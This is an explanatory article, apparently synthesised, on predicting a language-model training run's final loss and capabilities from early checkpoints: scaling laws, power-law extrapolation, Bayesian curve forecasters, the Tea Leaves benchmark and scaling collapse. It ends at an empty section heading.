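# Predicting a training run's final capabilities from early checkpoints and intermediate loss

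## Training runs, checkpoints and the two steps of a forecast

Predicting a training run's final capabilities means estimating, while a language model is still training, what the finished model will be able to do. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and throughout that time its developers can track how well it predicts text and save copies of it to test. Forecasting involves fitting curves to these measurements and understanding how skill at predicting text relates to abilities people care about, such as writing working code or finding a security hole.

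### Pretraining and checkpoints

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more.

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of most runs, developers feed the model huge amounts of text and compare the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens with the tokens that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the correct tokens would have received higher probabilities. Each adjustment is called a step. The learning rate sets how big the adjustment is, and developers vary it on a schedule during the run.

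Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, trained a 32-billion-parameter model. For most of the early part of the run, each step processed 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 33 million tokens. Training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with many more loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error) than the team had seen on its 8-billion-parameter model. Such spikes make real training curves less smooth than the lines researchers fit to them.

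A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers need checkpoints because they would otherwise lose the whole run if the hardware failed. A checkpoint is also a working model, so anyone who has it can run it on new text or test it on a benchmark. Companies seldom release their checkpoints, but Marin does for Delphi, a family of models it built to study scaling, which includes *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

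### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The standard measure of prediction error is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the beginning, look up the probability it gave to each token that followed, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. Suppose the model gave the three tokens after "I" these (invented) probabilities:

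| Next token | Probability | Nats (−ln p) | Bits (−log₂ p) | Bytes, with the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 | 7 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 | 5 |
| chocolate | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | | 4.159 | 6 | 22 |

The loss is 4.159 / 3 = 1.386 nats per token. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

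Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity can each be computed from the other, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as one metric.

Bits per byte spreads the total over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens: 6 / 22 = 0.27. Developers need it because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves the model with fewer but harder guesses, so its loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. When Marin compared the tokenizers of Llama 3, Llama 2 and NeoX, it did so in bits per byte. The conversion is

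$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 96 gigabytes of web text that came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. A loss of 3 nats per token on that text is therefore about 1.03 bits per byte.

### Forecasting from smaller runs and from the run itself

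One of the two ways to forecast a run's final loss is to train a series of smaller models to completion, fit a curve to their final losses and extend it to the big model. Developers can do this before the big run starts. Marin registered such a forecast in advance for the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The prediction came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

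That is about as good as published results get, and it takes extensive tuning of the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They saw no trend to fit with 4 combinations and got an accurate one only with 256. Small models are sensitive to their settings, and a badly tuned one adds noise that can hide the trend. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also show, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, that standard confidence intervals are too narrow once the forecast moves beyond the compute range of the fitted runs, which is where developers want to use it.

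The other way is to extrapolate from the part of the run that has already happened, called the prefix, to the end of the same run. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the early part of a training curve gives a rough prediction of the loss after much longer training. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a recent test of this idea, fits curves using only the points up to some fraction of a run, predicts the endpoint, and repeats this for different fractions.

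A prefix comes from the actual model, with its actual data, settings and bugs, whereas a forecast from smaller runs has to assume that the big run will behave like them. But a prefix covers only one model size, and its losses are usually measured before the learning rate has come down.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, the amount of data or the amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in each of these when the other two are not the bottleneck. For model size, their formula was $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. The formula's predicted loss approaches zero as the model grows, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve must flatten out before zero.

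The version most people now use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the final loss, in nats per token.
- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning the part that no predictor could guess.
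- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for having a model of limited size.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for having trained it on limited data, for a limited number of steps.
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that come out of the fit, as does $E$. They depend on the data and the tokenizer, so they don't carry over from one developer's models to another's.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the formula, obtaining $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. Printing $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

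Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions. With the corrected constants, the formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.97 nats. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, it gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00. The two runs used about the same compute, but Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points, so a difference of 0.03 nats can matter a lot. The original constants, even without the rounding, give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92 instead of 1.97. The two sets of constants were fitted to largely the same small runs, yet their predictions for Chinchilla differ by 0.05 nats, which is more than the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher.

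The formula also determines how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Compute $C$, measured in floating-point operations, is roughly $6ND$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that minimising $L$ for a fixed $C$ gives an optimal ratio of tokens to parameters proportional to $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, this ratio hardly changes with scale, and Besiroglu and colleagues put it at around 20 tokens per parameter.

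Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised enlarging both about equally. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the use of intermediate losses, because the loss partway through a long learning-rate schedule is higher than the final loss of a shorter run that completes its schedule. Later work, reviewed by Lourie and colleagues, also points to differences in how the two teams counted parameters and tuned their small models. The field spent two years training models that were too big for their data, partly because mid-run losses had been misread.

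If developers keep to the best ratio, $N$ and $D$ both follow from $C$, and the law shrinks to a single variable:

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $k$ is a constant. With the corrected values the exponent is about −0.18, so ten times the compute removes roughly a third of the loss above the floor.

### From early loss to a finished model

Most people want to know how well a model will perform on some task, so a forecast has two steps. The first predicts final loss from early loss, and the second predicts a task score from final loss. Marin's Delphi forecasts show why the second step needs a separate method. Below about 10²¹ floating-point operations of training, Marin's models score near chance on benchmarks, even though the probabilities they give to correct answers steadily improve. Marin therefore forecasts those probabilities first, then converts them into scores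 with an S-shaped curve fitted to a pool of other models. Errors from one stage carry into the next. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues) found that predicting benchmark scores directly from the training budget extrapolated better than going through an intermediate quantity.

Both steps cover only the base model, which is the model after pretraining. Developers then apply post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (RL), where the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the RL stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among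 other things. A forecast of the finished model must therefore account separately for what post-training adds.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known public forecasts of this sort are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the one-variable law above, written as $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. It reported that the prediction was very accurate, and published a chart but no error figure.

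OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from compute rather than loss. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as a power of compute, and extrapolated this trend to GPT-4. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

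The method needs a measurable pass rate from the small models, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model solved at least once given enough attempts. It therefore cannot forecast abilities that small models don't show at all, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

Hindsight Neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In every worked example in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. The model is then given a case that breaks this pattern, such as someone who took a terrible bet and won. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake, but a model that has learned to treat every winning bet as a good one will get it wrong. Earlier models got worse at this task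 as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline. OpenAI listed the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

### Why the forecast matters before the run ends

OpenAI wrote in the same report that predicting capabilities accurately is important for safety. A forecast in the middle of a run is useful because the developer can still stop training, and because safeguards take time to build. Both reasons applied in August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical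 capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Meanwhile, its engineers were isolating research systems from the internet and extending their monitoring, which took weeks and left many Astra workloads paused. OpenAI had already partly built the model by then, and a reliable forecast from early in pretraining would have let the engineers start sooner. A false alarm would be expensive, though, since OpenAI also described great cost and delay to its research.

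## Extrapolating a loss curve from the first part of a run

While a run is in progress its model size stays fixed. The size penalty in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is therefore a constant, and the loss depends only on $D$, the number of tokens so far:

$$L(D) = L_0 + A\,D^{-g}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that this model would approach with unlimited data. It is higher than the irreducible loss $E$ because it includes the penalty for the model's limited size. The constant $A$ scales the part of the loss above $L_0$, and $g$ sets how fast that part shrinks. The formula suits training at a constant learning rate, and later work has extended it to changing learning rates.

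### Fitting a power law to a prefix

Developers fit the formula by choosing the values of $L_0$, $A$ and $g$ that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the measured losses. This is easy for any guess at the floor $L_0$, because taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\ln(L - L_0) = \ln A - g \ln D$. A program can try many floors, keep the best fit, and use it to predict the loss at the planned number of tokens.

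The first part of a loss curve can predict the final loss very accurately. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, raising the learning rate from a low value during a short warmup and then holding it constant. From the first 120 billion tokens, about a quarter of the run, they predicted a final loss of 2.066, and the actual loss was 2.070.

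The weak point is the floor, because a run never gets near it. Suppose the loss is 2.60 after a tenth of a run and 2.45 after a fifth. Write $x$ for the fraction of the run completed, which changes only the scale of $A$. Curves with quite different floors pass through both points:

| Floor $L_0$ | $g$ | $A$ | Loss at x = 0.05 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.2 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
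| 1.6 | 0.234 | 0.583 | 2.78 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 2.18 |
| 1.8 | 0.300 | 0.401 | 2.79 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 2.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.415 | 0.231 | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.23 |

The three curves differ by only 0.002 nats at x = 0.15, so extra measurements between the two points would hardly help to choose among them. They differ by 0.024 nats at x = 0.05, but losses that early in a run are often the least reliable.

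This is because the estimate of the floor depends on how quickly the drops in loss shrink. Each time the data doubles, the loss drops by less, and the ratio of one drop to the next is $2^g$. If the latest drop was $d$, the floor is $d/(2^g - 1)$ below the current loss. When $g$ is small, the denominator is close to zero, so a slight error in it moves the estimated floor a long way. In the example, $d$ is 0.15. If the true floor is 1.8, an error of 0.006 nats in the loss at x = 0.05 moves the estimate to 1.66 or 1.90.

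Extrapolation determines the final loss much more precisely than the floor. Curves whose floors differ by 0.4 nats give final losses that differ by 0.05 nats, though that is still more than the predicted gap of 0.03 nats between Chinchilla and Gopher.

Zhou and colleagues also found a case where extrapolation failed. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model at four learning rates, fitted each loss curve up to 120 billion tokens and extended it to 200 billion. The predictions were close for three of the learning rates and clearly worse for the lowest, 8 × 10⁻⁵, which was about an eighth of the best rate they had found for that model size and amount of data. The model was changing so slowly that its loss had not begun to level off by 120 billion tokens, and the fitted curve kept falling steeply instead of flattening. When successive drops have not yet started to shrink, $2^g$ looks close to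 1 and the data barely constrain the floor. A curve can therefore fit the whole prefix closely and still predict the later loss badly.

### Forecasts with uncertainty

A single fitted curve gives a prediction but no estimate of its uncertainty. Researchers who tune neural networks had a practical use for that estimate, since they train many networks with different settings and want to stop the poor ones early without also stopping any that would improve late in training.

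Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, collected 11 formulas for rising, saturating accuracy curves, including a power law. No single formula fit every learning curve, so they used a weighted sum of all 11 plus random noise. They estimated the range of possible final accuracies with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples sets of parameters in proportion to how plausible each is given the data. Every 30 passes through the training data, their program estimated the chance that the network would beat the best one so far, and stopped training if it was below 5%. The method roughly halved the time needed to find good settings for image-recognition networks.

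Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. They assumed that the loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value, and mixed together decays $e^{-\lambda t}$ with many different rates $\lambda$. Averaging these over a gamma distribution of rates gives

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{t+\beta}\right)^{\alpha}$$

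where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the parameters of the gamma distribution. After a long time this falls like a power law, so the assumption is less different from the formula above than it sounds. A second Gaussian process links the final values of runs with similar settings, which lets a nearly finished run improve the forecast for a new one. The program pauses ("freezes") runs and resumes ("thaws") whichever looks most worth continuing. Domhan and colleagues noted, after hearing from its developers, that the method did not yet work well on deep networks, possibly because it allowed only one type of curve.

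MCMC is slow, and it has to start again for every new prefix. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, avoided this by training a network in advance. They generated up to 10 million artificial learning curves from a mixture of three formulas with random parameters and noise. They cut each curve at a random point and trained a transformer to predict the rest. The resulting network, LC-PFN, takes a real prefix and returns a probability distribution for each later point in one pass. It was over 10,000 times faster than MCMC and at least as good at predicting held-out parts of the artificial curves. They also tested it on 20,000 real curves from 53 datasets. On 45 of those datasets, using its predictions to stop runs early made the search for a good model two to six times faster.

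LC-PFN's predictions still depend on its training curves, which were all constructed to end better than they began. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) introduced a successor, FT-PFN, that can also take the settings and curves of other runs as input.

### Using checkpoints to fit scaling laws

All these methods were built mainly for small networks. For language models, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) did the largest study of how useful partial runs are for prediction, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They gathered losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, and measured how far each law's prediction was from the actual loss of the largest model in its family.

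Most earlier researchers had trained a separate model for each amount of data because they thought a changing learning rate makes intermediate losses misleading. Choshen and colleagues found that including intermediate checkpoints made predictions substantially better than using final losses alone, except for checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss is erratic and sometimes rises. For families such as OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Leaving out fewer tokens gave noisier results, and leaving out more made little difference.

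They also tried predicting a model's final loss from its own checkpoints alone, which works but needs about 30% of the run for a reliable estimate. They then used checkpoints of a smaller model to predict a larger model's loss, taking the constants for model size from another family. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model predicted the loss of the 7-billion version to within 1%, but the same approach missed the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model by 15% to 37%, depending on the smaller model's size.

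The best error Choshen and colleagues typically saw was 4%. They considered this accurate enough because retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. At a loss of 2 nats, 4% is 0.08 nats, well over twice the gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher. Their formula also ignores the learning-rate schedule, and an error this large would hide any resulting bias of a few hundredths of a nat. The study supports using checkpoints to choose between designs that differ a lot, but it does not show that checkpoints can predict final loss accurately enough to forecast abilities.

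It also found that, across families, a larger fitted exponent for data went with a larger multiplier, almost in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. One would expect this if the measurements determine the curve's height over the observed range much better than they determine each constant, which is also the problem with estimating the floor.

Teams also differ in how they use checkpoints to fit scaling laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, describes some teams that drop early checkpoints, one that keeps only the last 15%, and others that interpolate between checkpoints to hit a target amount of compute. Only 29 of the 51 papers it covers give this information, so readers often cannot tell which part of a training curve a published law was fitted to.

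### The Tea Leaves benchmark

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Tea Leaves, the broadest test of forecasting from the first part of a run. It uses 682 real training runs, made up of 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, and 232 "community" runs that 184 people and organisations posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The pretraining runs come from three open projects, Marin, DCLM and OLMoE.

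Each forecaster gets the first 20% of a run and predicts the metric at 30%, 40% and so on up to 100%. For pretraining and fine-tuning, the input is ten numbers, each the average over 2% of the run. Curve-fitting methods get only this input, while the 11 language models in the main comparison also get the run's settings, a description and extracts from the training code.

Since losses and rewards have different units, Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the last observed value. For each run $r$ they compute

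$$\rho(r) = \frac{\text{average absolute error of the forecast}}{\text{average absolute error of repeating the last value}}$$

They take the geometric mean of these ratios, first over the runs from each source and then over the sources, to get $R$. The skill score is $S = 1 - R$. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse is negative. If a method has a ratio of 0.25 on one run and 1.5 on another, the geometric mean is 0.61 and the skill is 0.39.

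| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | RL | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Best language model | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, had the best score on every set except fine-tuning. On pretraining, its lead over LC-PFN was within the margin of error. A plain power law, fitted as described above, scored 0.44 on the pretraining and fine-tuning runs together, compared with 0.62 for LC-PFN.

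A forecast can have a high skill score and still have an error large enough to matter. In the earlier illustration, a forecaster who assumed a floor of 1.6 when the true floor was 2.0 would score about 0.82 and still miss the final loss by 0.05 nats. The actual errors on Marin's pretraining runs were larger, averaging 0.150 nats for Claude Opus 5 and 0.252 for LC-PFN, compared with 0.533 for repeating the last value. Zhou and colleagues missed by only 0.004 nats, but they were predicting the final loss of a single well-tuned run at a constant learning rate. Tea Leaves draws on sweeps, sets of runs in which researchers vary settings such as the learning rate, so it includes many runs that nobody would choose to scale up.

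Some of the error is unavoidable. In one set of runs that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, final losses had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats when only the random seed changed. On 129 later runs, the best smooth curve they could fit to the whole run scored 0.90, while the best actual forecast scored 0.76.

### How much of the run is enough

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs with shorter and longer prefixes. The scores below all use the same yardstick, the error from waiting until 20% of the run and repeating the value there:

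| Share of the run shown | LC-PFN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.13 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

At 5%, LC-PFN's errors were more than twice those of the yardstick. The language models did better with short prefixes, probably because the settings and description contain information that the curve does not yet show. When warmup took up at least half of a pretraining prefix, this extra information cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third. On fine-tuning runs, however, the same model did markedly better with the curve alone. By the halfway point, the three forecasters were equally accurate. Part of the improvement by then comes from having less of the run left to predict.

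A description of the run matters most when training will change after the forecast. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and froze part of the network in half of them after the first 20% of the run. No method could detect the freeze from the earlier part of the curve. When told about it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs where only one run had the freeze. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would add 0.098 nats to the final loss, and the measured increase was 0.116.

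### Rewards and messy logs

RL runs are harder to forecast. Their usual metric is average reward, and over the first 20% of a run its random swings can be as large as its trend. Repeating the last value is then a strong forecast, and few methods beat it by much. The power law's skill score was 0.04. Zhao and colleagues excluded 17 of the 150 runs because the metric never changed after the prefix, which makes the skill score undefined.

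Models that predicted losses well did not necessarily predict rewards well. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on RL, because it kept predicting improvement that did not come. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.33 to 0.43 when it was given the description and code. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned small models to forecast runs. These matched the best language models on loss curves, but on RL none of them beat repeating the last value, and adding more public runs to their training data made them worse. LC-PFN's error relative to repeating the last value fell from 0.83 when it was given 20% of the run to 0.59 when it was given half. The reward curve is therefore a much poorer guide to how strong a model will be after RL than the pretraining loss curve is to the final loss.

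The main problem with the community runs was poor logging. A typical 2% window contained 7 logged points, compared with 59 in the other sets. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the other sets' logs to that density and added similar noise, even the best curve fitted in hindsight became less accurate, by 95% of the difference between the two kinds of run. A company that logs every step of its own run avoids this problem.

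### Runs that fail

A forecast of the final loss assumes that the run will finish normally. Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasters could predict failures. They took 100 runs that failed, for example through a collapse in reward or a jump in loss that never recovered, and matched each with two healthy runs. They then measured how often a monitor assigned the higher risk to the failing run in a random pair of one failing and one healthy run, where guessing would score 50%. When the monitor was given a window of the log ending 2% of the run's length before the failure, the strongest language models scored 73% to 74%. When the window ended 10% before the failure, Claude Opus 5 fell to 61% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 67%. LC-PFN did no better than chance at either distance, as expected for a network trained only on curves that improve.

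In a more realistic version, each monitor checked a run at up to four points and was allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general monitor, a set of decision trees using statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures. A rule that looked for sudden spikes in the loss caught 17%. One simple threshold caught 51%, but it used the same quantity that had defined 38 of the failures. The warning signs may be in data missing from the logs, such as the model's outputs or its internal activity.

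### Adding related runs

Predictions improved most when the model was also given curves from similar past runs. For 125 pretraining and fine-tuning questions, Zhao and colleagues searched a database of 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings, excluding any from the same sweep, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol their complete curves. Its error fell by 39%. Three random runs reduced it by only 3%. With a database of 17 runs, the error fell by 10%, which could have been chance. Similar runs help because they show how similar curves continued, which can't be determined from the first part of a curve alone.

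The gain did not require a language model. Given the same three runs, FT-PFN scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80, although FT-PFN had scored only 0.29 on the main pretraining and fine-tuning sets with the prefix alone. Zhao and colleagues also let the language models write code and search the literature without giving them more data. This helped far less, raising skill by at most 0.11 while multiplying the cost by 2 to 18.

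## Comparing a run's loss curve with those of smaller models

A developer can create similar runs by training small models with the same recipe as the large one, instead of searching a database for past runs as Zhao and colleagues did. After a simple rescaling, the small and large models' loss curves can match almost exactly, which researchers call scaling collapse. The developer can then use the curve of a finished small run to predict the rest of an unfinished large run's curve.

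### Rescaling the curves

The rescaling removes the differences in length and height between the curves. It measures progress as the fraction $x$ of the run completed, and loss relative to its final value:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT) - \hat{L}}{L(T) - \hat{L}}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps, $L(xT)$ is the loss after a fraction $x$ of them, and $L(T)$ is the final loss. The offset $\hat{L}$ is either an estimate of the irreducible loss or zero. Every rescaled curve ends at 1 by construction, so only the earlier parts can show whether the curves agree.

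If they do, the forecast takes one division. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's loss was 3.36 after 30% of its run and 3.00 at the end. With an offset of zero, $\ell(0.3)$ is 3.36 / 3.00 = 1.12. A large model with a loss of 2.52 after 30% of its run should then finish at 2.52 / 1.12 = 2.25. In practice, developers pick the final loss that best aligns the whole partial curve with the reference, which reduces the effect of noise at any single point.

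Unlike a power law fitted to the early part of a run, this forecast does not require an estimate of the loss floor. The small run provides the curve's shape, including how it flattens, so only the final loss is unknown. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the shapes of the two curves match. A 1% error in the reference value causes a 1% error in the forecast. At a loss of 2, that is 0.02 nats, or two-thirds of the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher.

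### Why the curves match

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, showed that the match follows from the scaling law if each model gets the compute-optimal amount of data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best split of compute makes the data penalty $B/D^{\beta}$ equal to $r = \alpha/\beta$ times the size penalty $A/N^{\alpha}$, whatever the model's size. At a constant learning rate, a model partway through its run has seen $xD$ tokens, so its data penalty is $x^{-\beta}$ times the final one. Subtracting the irreducible loss and dividing by the final value gives

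$$\ell(x) = \frac{1 + r\,x^{-\beta}}{1 + r}$$

and both $N$ and $D$ have dropped out. A decaying learning rate changes the shape, but Qiu and colleagues' model of training noise implies that it changes it in nearly the same way at every size.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on small tasks. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the pixels of small greyscale images or the text of chess games, and simpler networks to learn an artificial function. For each task, they compared how much the rescaled curves varied across model sizes with how much they varied across random seeds at one size. At a constant learning rate, the two were about equal. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves varied less across sizes than across seeds, in some cases for the last half of training.

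That is possible because each curve is divided by its own final loss. A run that is slightly lucky at 70% of training usually finishes slightly lucky too, and the division cancels the luck. A forecast from a partial curve can therefore use information about the run's luck that isn't available before the run starts.

Even small mistakes in how the training recipe scales with model size can stop the curves from matching. In the simpler networks, using one learning rate for every width instead of scaling it properly separated the curves, even at sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. In the chess models, increasing the data slightly too fast with model size shifted the larger models' curves down. A developer can use these mismatches to find mistakes in a recipe, but a small mistake of this kind also biases the forecast.

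### Tokens per parameter, the AdamW timescale and the schedule

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the work to language models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They used a standard rule to adjust the initial weights and learning rate to the model's size, and found that the loss curves then match when the models have the same tokens per parameter, AdamW timescale and learning-rate schedule.

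Tokens per parameter is $D/N$, the training data divided by the model size. A model with more tokens per parameter makes most of its progress early, and then its loss curve flattens. Bergsma and colleagues derive a formula for the loss under a constant learning rate. With both exponents at 0.35, the formula predicts that 30% of the way through a run at 20 tokens per parameter, the loss above the irreducible floor is 26% higher than its final value. At 234 tokens per parameter, it is 16% higher.

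AdamW is the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the weight updates, in most language-model training. At each step it also shrinks every weight by a small fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a setting called weight decay. Old updates therefore fade, and the weights behave like an average over roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates. Dividing by the number of steps gives the timescale as a fraction of the run:

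$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T} = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

where $B$ is now the batch size, the number of tokens per step. At $\tau = 0.1$, the average covers about a tenth of the run. A small $\tau$ lets the model move away from its random starting weights quickly but leaves more noise in them, while a large $\tau$ averages out more noise and slows early progress. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately in 610-million-parameter models. Curves with the same $\tau$ had very similar shapes, whichever of the three had changed.

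Weight decay may have this effect because it limits how large the weights grow. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) that the loss depends mainly on the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. When they matched this ratio throughout training, runs with very different learning rates had loss curves that typically differed by a few thousandths.

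Earlier work by Bergsma's team found that the best $\tau$ depends only on tokens per parameter. A developer who holds tokens per parameter fixed and tunes $\tau$ well therefore gets matching loss curves as a by-product. The curves of Meta's Llama-2 models do not match because Meta did neither. It trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on the same 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 and 154 tokens per parameter, and $\tau$ also varied within the family.

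It is still unclear what offset to subtract from the loss. Qiu and colleagues got the best match by subtracting the irreducible loss, as their derivation requires, but Bergsma and colleagues got it by subtracting nothing and have not explained why. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and a constant learning rate, the scaling law predicts that, 30% of the way through a run at 20 tokens per parameter, a 300-million-parameter model's loss is 10.5% above its final value and a 3.9-billion-parameter model's is 5.3% above. Forecasting the large model's final loss from the small model's curve would then give a value about 0.11 nats too low. The errors that Bergsma and colleagues measured with a decaying learning rate were much smaller, but a developer would still be wise to check the match on a model of intermediate size first.

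### Celerity and a fault in the 1.8B run

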